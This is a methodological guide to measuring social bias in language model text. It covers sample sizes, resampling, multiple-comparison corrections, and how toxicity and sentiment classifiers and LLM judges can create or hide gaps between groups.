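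The number of texts needed depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real one. For independent texts, a sample-size formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reduces to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. The calculation is then

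n = 2.8² × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 texts per group.

With 2,000 texts, the gap is twice its standard error, and the test would detect it only about half the time, falling to about one time in six with 500 texts.

Continuations of the same prompt are not independent, so 3,800 texts per group is a minimum in most designs. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts through two models, 100 times each. One prompt, an unfinished remark about a band of merry Trump supporters, led to toxic text 27 times in LLaMA and 3 times in OLMo. If one prompt differed that much between two groups in a test that ran 38 prompts 100 times per group, it alone would create a gap of 24/3,800, or 0.6 percentage points, between the groups' toxicity rates.

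If any two texts from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ and there are m texts per prompt, the required number of texts grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 25 texts per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, and the tester needs about 13,000 texts per group.

Treating related questions as independent makes results look too precise. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated that way. On another test the difference was only 10%, so testers have to measure the effect on their own data.

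A bootstrap that resamples prompts gives a confidence interval for the gap. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the continuations of each prompt together and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses this method with 100 prompts and 100 texts per prompt. A bias test should also keep both halves of a counterfactual pair together. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, keeping related comparisons together widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models.

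Prompts that share a template are also related. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) therefore resamples templates first and then items within each template. It has only three or four templates, too few for this method to give a dependable interval, so it also reports a simpler one. Huang and colleagues similarly use only ten templates per attribute, so their 290,000 texts about occupations give precise results for those ten sentences but much weaker evidence about others.

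Using counterfactual pairs recovers some precision in the estimated gap between groups. Some prompts lead to gloomier text whichever group they mention, and subtracting one prompt's average score from its counterpart's removes this shared variation. If the prompt averages for the two groups are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gap. Miller recommends paired differences for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to comparing two groups on matched prompts.

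A permutation test on pairs should swap the group labels of a whole pair at once instead of shuffling individual texts. With ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do this, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five pairs it is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, however many continuations the tester collects.

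### Testing many groups at once

Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If a model treated all 29 occupations alike, a tester who compared all 406 pairs at the 5% level would still expect about 20 significant gaps.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. A pair then counts as significantly different only if its p-value is below 0.05/406, or about 0.00012. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but distinguishing toxic rates of 2% and 3% then takes about 10,700 independent texts per group instead of 3,800. A permutation test also needs more than 8,000 shuffles to produce such a small p-value.

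The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k/406, where k is its position in the list, and reports the corresponding gap and all those before it. The procedure suits an exploratory search in which a few false alarms are acceptable, especially if the tester then checks the reported gaps on fresh texts.

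Choosing a few comparisons before collecting data avoids many false alarms. The summary statistic, threshold and classifier should also be chosen in advance, because trying several and reporting the largest gap produces more false alarms. None of these statistical tests can detect a fault in the classifier, and if such a fault creates a false gap, a larger sample will only make that gap more statistically significant.

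## How the choice of classifier changes the result

A second classifier can reveal a fault in the first. If a tester scores the same texts with another classifier and the gap between groups changes, the change must come from the classifiers. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found that some classifiers disagreed about which group scored higher.

### The same texts with two tools

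They expressed bias as a ratio, dividing the score for texts about women by the score for texts about men, so 1 means no difference. Two of their comparisons show the problem:

| Texts | Property | Tool | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sentiment | VADER | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 | Sentiment | DistilBERT | 0.94 |
| GPT-3, one setting | Toxicity | Detoxify | 1.83 |
| GPT-3, same texts | Toxicity | Perspective API | 0.85 |

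The two sentiment ratios are on opposite sides of 1, but both are close. Two imperfect tools could easily produce them even if GPT-2 wrote about men and women in much the same tone. The toxicity ratios are harder to explain this way. Detoxify rated the texts about women 83% more toxic than those about men, while Perspective rated them 15% less toxic.

The toxicity ratios come from a table whose caption does not give the order of the groups. The paper puts women first wherever it gives an order, so the table probably does too. If the order were reversed, Detoxify would rate the men's texts as more toxic and Perspective the women's, so the tools would still contradict each other.

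The DistilBERT result is more doubtful. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT that developers can fine-tune for many tasks. The paper links to *distilbert-base-cased-distilled-squad*, a version that Hugging Face labels "Question Answering". According to Microsoft Azure's page for the model, its developers fine-tuned it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Such a model finds the words in a passage that answer a question and has no output for positive or negative sentiment, so anyone who loaded it as a sentiment classifier would probably get meaningless scores.

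A mistaken link is the more likely explanation, since sentiment versions of DistilBERT are easy to find. The requirements list in the released code, feyzaakyurek's *bias-textgen*, includes VADER and Detoxify but no DistilBERT model, so it does not show which one the paper used. The ratio of 0.94 is therefore weaker evidence than the toxicity comparison.

### Why ratios of small scores swing widely

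Most generated texts get toxicity scores near zero, so a few high-scoring texts can determine a group's average. Suppose a model writes 100 texts about women and 100 about men, and Detoxify scores each at 0.01. If one of the women's texts were replaced with the sentence about the murdered bride, which Detoxify scored at 0.98, the women's total would rise from 1.00 to 1.97, and the ratio of the women's total to the men's would rise from 1 to 1.97. If another tool scored that sentence at 0.05 and the other texts at 0.01, the ratio would be only 1.04. If Detoxify scored the other texts at 0.30 instead of 0.01, the same sentence would raise the ratio to only 1.02.

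If a and b are the correct averages for the two groups, and e_A and e_B are the average errors of the classifier, the measured ratio is

(a + e_A) / (b + e_B).

An error of 0.005 in a changes the ratio by 0.5 when b is 0.01, but by less than 0.02 when b is 0.30.

Tools can also produce very different ratios while agreeing about every text. Suppose both tools give one of the women's 100 texts a score of 0.9 and treat all the other texts as harmless, but one tool gives harmless texts 0.001 and the other gives them 0.05. The ratio is about 10 with the first tool and 1.17 with the second, although the difference in means is about 0.009 with both. The two ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1 only if the tools disagree about particular texts.

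In a 2026 study, Tenorio and colleagues used Detoxify to score continuations of BOLD prompts about Black and white people. For one model, Gemma-3-1B, Detoxify rated 0.49% of the texts about Black people as toxic and none of those about white people, so the ratio of the two rates has no finite value. The percentages fit a sample of about 1,850 texts per group, which would mean only nine toxic texts. Because a ratio can depend on so few texts, testers should report the number of toxic texts for each group beside it.

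### The classifier beside other choices

In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, the prompt set, the length of the texts and the temperature also affected the results. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared five families of language models on six sets of prompts. When they ran Meta's LLaMA 7B on RealToxicityPrompts with two combinations of temperature and sampling method, the toxic share of its texts was 0.79% with the more cautious settings and 1.74% with the more varied ones. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* similarly found that settings which produce more diverse text also produce more negative sentiment and regard, and that differences between groups change significantly with the settings. Das and Balke, however, had found that toxicity generally fell as temperature rose, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the models and prompts.

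Changing the prompts can reverse a comparison between two models. Esiobu and colleagues used the same regard classifier to score texts generated from Sheng and colleagues' templates and from a larger set, made by putting hundreds of other group names into those templates. With the original templates, 34.6% of the texts from the smallest BlenderBot 3 model had negative regard, compared with 25.1% for the largest GPT-2. With the larger set, the figures were 11.6% and 18.5%.

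Changing the prompt set, length or temperature produces new texts, so two conflicting results may both correctly describe how a model behaves in different conditions. When only the classifier changes, the texts stay the same. If two classifiers are supposed to measure the same property but disagree about which group scores higher, at least one of them is wrong about these texts, or their makers define the property differently.

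Akyürek and colleagues proposed a table that shows the results for different settings and tools side by side, including the conflicting Detoxify and Perspective ratios. This makes it harder to publish only the combination of settings and tools that gives the most striking result. The table would be more useful if it also gave each group's score.

### Classifiers and LLM judges against human ratings

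When two tools disagree, human ratings can help show which is closer to the truth. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ratings from four common classifiers and ten LLM judges with human ratings. They had Grok 4.1 write sentences with varying sentiment or toxicity, and tested the tools on 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people rated each sentence for sentiment and 15 rated each sentence for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7.

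The judges included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested each judge with three prompts of increasing detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which gave 120 combinations of judge, prompt and scale for each property. They converted all scores to the 1-to-7 scale and calculated two kinds of error. The average error is the mean difference between a tool's scores and the human ratings, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. The error per text is the mean absolute difference.

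| Property | Tool | Size of average error | Error per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | VADER | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| Sentiment | TextBlob | 0.02 | 1.46 |
| Sentiment | LLM judges | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Toxicity | Detoxify | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Toxicity | Perspective API | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | LLM judges | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The figures for the judges are averages over all 120 combinations. TextBlob, like VADER, is a sentiment classifier based on a word list and rules.

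For sentiment, the word-list tools were almost exactly right on average but often wrong about individual sentences. Their errors probably cancelled because the sentences ranged from very negative to very positive. When VADER finds no word from its list, it gives a neutral score, which is too high for a gloomy sentence and too low for a cheerful one. These errors might not cancel in a model's continuations if most of those are cheerful.

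The toxicity classifiers rated the sentences as much less toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that judges are largely preferable for this task. However, the comparison favours the judges because they answered much the same question as the human raters.

### How much of the toxicity error comes from the scale

Detoxify and Perspective estimate how likely people are to call a text toxic, while the human raters in this study scored how toxic it was. Converting the classifiers' probabilities to a severity scale can create errors even if the probabilities are perfect.

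The simplest way to convert a probability p to the 1-to-7 severity scale is 1 + 6p. Raters might score a sentence with a mild stereotype as 3, or "somewhat toxic", even if only 10% of people would call it toxic when asked for a yes or no. The ideal classifier would output 0.10 for this sentence, which converts to 1.6 and is 1.4 points too low. A flawless classifier would therefore have a larger error on this sentence than Detoxify's average of 1.03. The converted score can also be too high, since a mild insult that 95% of people call toxic would get 6.7.

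The direction of the errors suggests that this mismatch matters. Let U be the average amount by which Detoxify scored too low, counting zero for the other texts, and let O be the average amount by which it scored too high. Then

U + O = 1.31 and U − O = 1.03,

which gives U = 1.17 and O = 0.14. Nearly 90% of Detoxify's total error therefore came from scoring too low. The figure for Perspective is 92%. Errors that fall so heavily on one side could arise if people rarely call mildly offensive sentences toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters, and on those a probability near 1 would have matched a severity near 7.

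The LLM judges' results also suggest that the scale matters. Their average toxicity error was 0.31 on the scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 on the other scales. In the most extreme case, changing only the scale moved one judge's average toxicity score by 0.93 points, almost as much as Detoxify's average error.

The conversion probably does not explain everything. The raters were instructed to count discriminatory language as toxic, and the judges' prompts included an example, scored 4, that called Southerners "too slow and polite" to get things done. A classifier trained mostly to recognise rude comments may miss such a sentence. Vaugrante and Hagendorff point out that judges still did better without any examples, with an average error of 0.21, but the judges had to rate severity even with the shortest prompt.

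A fairer comparison would use rank correlations with the human ratings, because a conversion doesn't change these correlations if it keeps the texts in the same order. Another option is to fit the conversion on some of the human ratings and test it on the rest.

### Accurate scores and accurate gaps

The study did not compare social groups, so it does not show which tool would measure a gap between them most accurately. If e_A and e_B are again the classifier's average errors for the two groups, then

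measured gap in means = true gap + (e_A − e_B).

A classifier's errors distort the measured gap between two groups only if its average error differs between them. If Detoxify scored every text 1.03 points too low, the gap would still be correct. But a classifier that scored texts about one group 0.3 points too high and texts about the other 0.3 points too low would add 0.6 points to the gap, even though its average error would be zero.

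Errors on individual texts distort the gap between two groups' average scores less if they are unrelated to the group. Suppose VADER's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the tester scores 1,000 texts per group. The errors then add a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.07 points, to the gap.

Accuracy on individual texts still matters because it limits the error in the gap. If the groups are the same size, that error cannot exceed twice the error per text. For sentiment, the limit is 0.74 points for an average judge and 2.36 for VADER, if their errors on a model's continuations are like those in the study. The actual error in the gap is probably much smaller.

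The error also doesn't cancel when a tester counts texts above a threshold. A tool that scores every text too low moves some below the threshold, and may move more for one group than for the other. Nor does the error cancel if the tool compresses the scale. If scores rise by only half a point for each point of true severity, the measured gap in means is half the true gap.

### Using an LLM as the scorer

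An LLM judge can score properties for which no classifier exists, because the tester defines the property in the prompt. But the scores then depend on that definition, the scale and the model used as the judge.

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, the choice of judge model usually determined whether the scores were too high or too low. No judge was consistently best. GLM-5.3, for example, came first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity and ninth in two others. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three on the seven-point scales but eighth to tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. The finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, gave somewhat smaller errors overall. A detailed prompt with examples made little difference for sentiment but improved agreement with people for toxicity. People also agreed with each other less about toxicity than about sentiment.

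Averaging three judges based on different models reduced the average error by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Most of the benefit came from using different models, and adding more than three judges helped little. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share, and these judges agreed closely. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97 for sentiment and 0.96 for toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

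A judge may also favour text from related models. In a separate task, the judges marked answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro as correct or incorrect. For one judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 97% of mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may have favoured a model from the same company, although it could simply be lenient. In a bias test, it is safer to use a judge from a different company than the model under test.

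Testers should also check an LLM judge on their own texts. According to an analysis that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, fewer than 8% of studies of generated text that use such a judge explicitly validate it against human judgment.

### Whether the tools agree in recent studies

Researchers still use the older classifiers. Tenorio and colleagues used VADER, Detoxify and the regard classifier from Sheng and colleagues in their 2026 study of differential privacy. Marcuzzi and colleagues used VADER and Toxic-BERT, a classifier from the makers of Detoxify, to study quantization.

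Tenorio and colleagues scored the same continuations with all three tools. For regard and sentiment, they averaged the sizes of the gaps in positive, neutral and negative texts. For toxicity, they used the gap in the share of toxic texts. These are the gaps between Black and white people on BOLD, in percentage points:

| Model | Regard | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma-1B (differential privacy) | 1.01 | 3.09 | 0.27 |
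| Gemma-3-1B | 1.80 | 2.80 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.34 | 3.81 | 0.05 |

VaultGemma has the smallest gap in regard, Gemma-3 in sentiment and Gemma-2 in toxicity. The classifiers can disagree without any of them being wrong, because regard and sentiment are different properties, as Sheng and colleagues showed. The disagreement could also be due to chance. With 1,850 texts per group and a label that applies to 30% of them, the standard error of a single gap is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between these models.

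The tools agreed much better on HolisticBias, a set of sentence templates with over 600 descriptions of people. For all three models, texts about Black people were more often rated negative in regard, more often negative in sentiment and more often toxic than texts about white people. Nine comparisons with the same result are better evidence than any one of them, although they are not independent, because the three tools scored the same texts. It is therefore more reasonable to look for agreement on the direction of a gap than on which model has the smallest gap.

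Marcuzzi and colleagues found that a model's level of toxicity can change greatly while the gaps between groups hardly change. They used a version of BOLD that led models to write toxic text about a group, and 88.9% of the replies from the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B were toxic. One strong form of quantization reduced this to 24.8%, but differences between groups rarely changed by more than five points across the models and methods. The same quantization lowered Llama's average sentiment from 74.3 to 63.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, so the compressed model looked much better on toxicity and slightly worse on sentiment. Some of the drop in toxicity may reflect poorer writing, because an LLM judge tended to rate replies as less useful after this form of quantization.

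Esiobu and colleagues used three classifiers but assigned only one to each set of prompts. Perspective scored RealToxicityPrompts, the regard classifier scored the templates, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech and harmless text, scored BOLD and two other sets. They used the ToxiGen classifier for BOLD because the classifier Dhamala and colleagues had used was not publicly available. This design makes it impossible to separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the prompts.

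One of Meta's OPT models had the highest overall rate of negative text on all six sets of prompts, but the model with the highest bias score varied. It was OPT-175B on BOLD, GPT-2 Large on ToxiGen and BLOOM 3B on the original regard templates.

The bias score itself is part of the problem. Esiobu and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for each group's rate of toxic or negative text, and count the group as disadvantaged if the top of the interval is above the model's overall rate. If a model treats every group the same and the tester has plenty of texts for each, the top of the interval will be above the overall rate for about 97.5% of the groups. A fair model would therefore get a bias score near the maximum.

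Smaller samples also tend to raise the score, because they widen the intervals. In BlenderBot 3, a technique called self-debiasing increased the score on four of five sets of prompts, although human raters suggested that it can reduce bias. For some of these runs, Esiobu and colleagues used only a random tenth of the prompts, which alone could have raised the score.

### Scoring with two tools and reading the disagreements

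A tester can guard against many of these problems by scoring the same texts with at least two tools that work differently. VADER and TextBlob are a poor pair because both rely on word lists. Detoxify and Perspective are not ideal either, because both were trained on related data. An LLM judge pairs better with a word list for sentiment and with Detoxify for toxicity.

For toxicity, the tester first counts the texts that both tools flag, that only one flags and that neither flags, separately for each group. The following counts are invented, but they produce the same two ratios as the GPT-3 comparison:

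| | Texts about women | Texts about men |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools flag the text | 7 | 8 |
| Only tool 1 flags it | 15 | 4 |
| Only tool 2 flags it | 4 | 5 |
| Neither tool flags it | 974 | 983 |

Tool 1 flags 22 texts about women and 12 about men, a ratio of 1.83. Tool 2 flags 11 about women and 13 about men, a ratio of 0.85. The tools disagree on 28 of the 2,000 texts, few enough for a person to read in less than an hour. Those 28 texts account for the entire difference between the two ratios, because the texts on which the tools agree add equally to both tools' counts.

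If one tool flags far more texts than the other, the tester can set the thresholds so that both tools flag the same share of all the texts combined. This removes disagreements that arise only because one tool generally gives higher scores. For sentiment, the tester can rank all the texts by each tool's scores and start by reading those whose ranks differ most. If there are too many disagreements to read, a random sample from each group is enough.

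At least two people should read the texts without seeing the tools' scores and use a written definition to decide whether each text has the property. Hiding the group's name also helps, where the text still makes sense without it. The readers should also note what might have misled a tool, such as a disclaimer, a quotation or a description of violence.

Suppose the readers find that, of the 15 texts about women that only tool 1 flagged, 11 describe crimes against a woman without insulting her, like the sentence about the bride. Excluding those 11 would leave tool 1 with 11 flagged texts about women and 12 about men, and its ratio would fall to 0.92. The tester must apply the same rule to the men's texts, including those that both tools flagged. If the readers cannot agree, the tools may differ because people disagree about what counts as toxic, and the tester should report both gaps.

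A tester who reads only the disagreements will miss any error that both tools make. The tester should therefore also read a random sample of texts on which the tools agree, drawn separately for each group. In the example, if both tools were wrong about 1% of the texts that neither flagged, that would be about 20 texts, nearly as many as all the disagreements.

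## When the classifier is itself biased

Two classifiers can agree on every text and still make the same mistake about one group, for example because both were trained on comments that often insulted that group. Such a mistake can make the language model appear to treat groups differently when it doesn't, or hide a real difference.

### How a fair model can look biased

A toxicity classifier can miss toxic texts and can flag harmless ones. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of toxic texts that it flags, and f its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. If a share θ of the texts is truly toxic, the classifier flags a share

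p = s × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Suppose a model writes toxic text 2% of the time about each of two groups, A and B. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 for both, but its false positive rate is 1% for A and 4% for B. The flagged shares are

p_A = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 2.58%

p_B = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.98 = 5.52%.

The model treats the groups alike, but the classifier makes it appear to write toxic text about B more than twice as often. With 1,000 texts per group, the gap of 2.94 percentage points is over three times its standard error, so a significance test would support the wrong conclusion. High accuracy does not prevent this error, since the classifier labels about 97% of the texts correctly.

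The same errors can hide a real gap. If 5% of the texts about A and 1.25% of those about B were toxic, the classifier would flag 4.95% of each, so a model that produced toxic text about A four times as often would look fair.

When toxic text is rare, a difference between the groups in the false positive rate f distorts the measured gap far more than an equal difference in the sensitivity s. At a true rate of 2%, each percentage point of difference in f adds 0.98 points to the gap, while each point in s adds only 0.02. If s and f are the same for both groups, the classifier cannot create a gap, but it shrinks a real one to (s − f) times its true size.

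### Errors that depend on the group's name

Researchers found errors of this kind before testers began using classifiers on generated text. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) covered 219 competition entries. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used eleven templates to build 8,640 sentences, such as "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", and varied the person. Of the 36 entries that predicted sentiment, 29 gave consistently lower scores to sentences with African American names, four gave higher scores, and three showed no significant difference. For gender, 22 scored the sentences about women higher and nine scored those about men higher.

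The average differences were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. For race, the 29 entries differed by about 0.01 on average, too little to explain a gap like the 0.13 between bakers and accountants. But a tester with a large sample could still mistake a difference of 0.01 for bias in the model. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each group has 5,000 texts, the standard error of the gap is 0.004, and an error of 0.01 would be statistically significant.

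Toxicity classifiers have had larger faults. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussion comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A network that learned little else about the word would give any sentence containing it a score near 0.58. They reduced the problem by adding 4,620 harmless texts containing the over-represented words to the training data.

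Later classifiers still have this bias to some degree. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, compared Perspective API with human labels for 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments more often if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Its errors were enough to produce a false finding that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. The human labels showed no detectable relationship.

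Demchak, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, tested four classifiers that researchers use on generated text. They took sentences from a collection of stereotypes and put a group's name and a short phrase in front of each. For example, "The Finnish man was very energetic" became "Males usually think that the Finnish man was very energetic", with matching versions for "Females" and "Non-binaries". The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. VADER and DistilBERT measure sentiment here.

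| Names swapped | VADER | DistilBERT | Detoxify | Regard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Profession | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Race | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.032 |
| Religion | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.163 |

For race, Detoxify's average toxicity score was 0.267 with "Blacks", 0.098 with "Asians" and 0.096 with "Whites". VADER's scores did not change, as expected if its word list has no values for these group names.

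Demchak and colleagues call the regard classifier the most biased of the four, with the largest disparities, especially for race and religion. Their figures support this only for religion, where "Atheists" received much worse scores than the other groups. For race, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages is five times as large for Detoxify as for the regard classifier. If we divide the lowest average by the highest instead of subtracting, Detoxify has the largest disparity in all four categories.

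Detoxify's difference may not all be error, because the added words change what the sentences say. "Blacks usually think that ..." attributes a prejudice to a whole group, and many readers find the noun "Blacks" more offensive than "Whites", so people might also rate the two versions differently. A cleaner test would use sentences that make no claim about the group, such as "My Black neighbour bakes bread" and "My white neighbour bakes bread". Still, the difference is large enough that nobody should take a racial gap measured with Detoxify at face value.

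### Dialect and language

A classifier can also react to how a text is written, even if the text names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. They used a program to estimate which tweets were in African American English and which were in a variety of English associated with white speakers. One classifier labeled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in the white-associated variety. For the other classifier, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0% and 4.5%. Perspective showed a similar pattern. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English do not consider the second sentence toxic.

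The human labels were part of the cause of this bias. Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average was 0.55 when raters saw only the text and 0.44 when they were also told the tweet's likely dialect. A classifier trained on labels from raters who saw only the text would learn their mistakes, and a tester who checked it against the same kind of labels would not discover them.

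*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) scored 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects with Toxic-BERT, the classifier that Marcuzzi and colleagues used in their study of quantization. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. This is weaker evidence of classifier error than the earlier study provides, because Ghimire had no human labels and assumed that every tweet was harmless. The tweets also differed in content, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in toxicity.

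Dialect can affect a bias test when a model changes its style depending on the group in the prompt. If the model writes informal dialogue for Black characters and standard English for white ones, a toxicity classifier may score the two differently even though neither text insults anyone. This difference in style is not toxicity, though it may be a stereotype worth reporting.

Perspective's errors also depend on the language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that it scored German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages. On average, moderators relying on its scores would have acted on four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. A tester therefore cannot use raw Perspective scores to decide whether a model is more toxic in German than in English. Comparing two groups within German is safer, but the classifier can still distort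 the gap between them if it raises scores near the threshold for one group more than for the other.

### When an LLM judge changes its standard

LLM judges can agree closely with human labels overall and still apply different standards to different groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested for this in September 2026 with HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. They used 421 templates, each with seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They asked four LLMs from Chinese companies to classify each sentence and explain the decision.

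All four classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences classified correctly) above 95% on the full HateCheck set. But Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful sentences about women than for the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. In its explanations, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the version about trans people as hostility towards a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women.

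Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not produce a statistically significant improvement. Hy4 also began to miss more hateful sentences about immigrants because the definition does not list them, and its excess miss rate for that group rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

The effect of such misses depends on the prompts. If 2% of a model's texts about each group are hateful, a miss rate 8.3 points higher for women lowers their flagged share by only 0.17 points. The effect could be much larger in a test designed to provoke abuse. With the prompts Marcuzzi and colleagues used, almost 89% of one model's replies were toxic. At that rate, the same difference in misses would lower the flagged share for women by about 7 points and make the model appear less toxic toward women than toward other groups.

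False alarms were a smaller problem. One judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of this difference came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical templates, most of the differences in false alarms disappeared. A tester who compares error rates on sentences that differ between groups can therefore mistake a difference in content for bias in the judge.

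Spelling can also affect a classifier's judgment. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges whether each of 3,822 replies favoured one of two people or neither. The replies answered questions such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. Ryu and colleagues then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and asked again.

| Judge | Changed from neutral to taking a side | Changed from taking a side to neutral |
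|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama reversed about 11% of the roughly 2,100 verdicts that were originally neutral and only 0.1% of the roughly 1,700 that were originally one-sided, so the imbalance does not come from having more neutral replies to change. GPT-5.4 changed its verdicts almost equally often in both directions. When the researchers combined several kinds of noise, neutral verdicts changed to biased ones most often for religion and disability and least often for gender.

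Adding informal spellings and particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah" and "yaar", changed 12% of Llama's verdicts, slightly more than typing errors did. This may relate to the evidence on dialect, but Ryu and colleagues left the grammar unchanged and so did not test real dialects. They also did not check whether the person the judge picked was the one a stereotype would suggest. Their results therefore show that a weak judge finds more one-sidedness in messy text, but not that it finds more prejudice.

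Commercial chat models seldom misspell words, so this should rarely affect an ordinary test. It could matter if the tester asks for informal messages, samples at a high temperature or tests a heavily compressed model. A strong judge is the simplest protection. The tester can also add the same misspellings to a few hundred texts about each group and see whether the gap between groups changes.

### Swapping and masking names

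The easiest way to check a classifier is to change the group's name in a text and keep everything else the same. The best texts to use are the model's own continuations, because they contain the kind of language the classifier has to score. The tester takes the continuations about group B, replaces every reference to B with the matching reference to group A, and scores them again.

Let F(T, g) be the flagged share of a set of texts T when they name group g, and let T_A and T_B be the texts the model wrote about each group. The measured gap is then

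F(T_B, B) − F(T_A, A) = [F(T_B, B) − F(T_B, A)] + [F(T_B, A) − F(T_A, A)].

The bracket with T_B in both terms shows the name's effect on the classifier's output, because only the name changes. The other bracket shows the difference between the texts when both sets name A. In the example with false positive rates of 1% and 4%, if the name causes all the extra false alarms, the flagged share of B's texts falls from 5.52% to 2.58% after the swap. The name's effect then accounts for the whole gap of 2.94 points, and the difference between the texts is zero. The tester should also swap B's name into A's texts, since the name's effect may depend on the sentence.

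Swapping the group named in a text doesn't show whether the classifier scores a dialect differently, because the dialect stays in the text. A swap can also produce nonsense, for example if a text about Muslims mentions Ramadan and the tester changes only the name of the religion. The tester should leave out such texts for both groups.

The next step is to mask the group names and score the text again. If the gap in scores remains, the names alone did not cause it. If the gap disappears, the classifier's bias may have caused it, but masking also removes insults that depend on the group's name, so a model that insults women could still pass the test.

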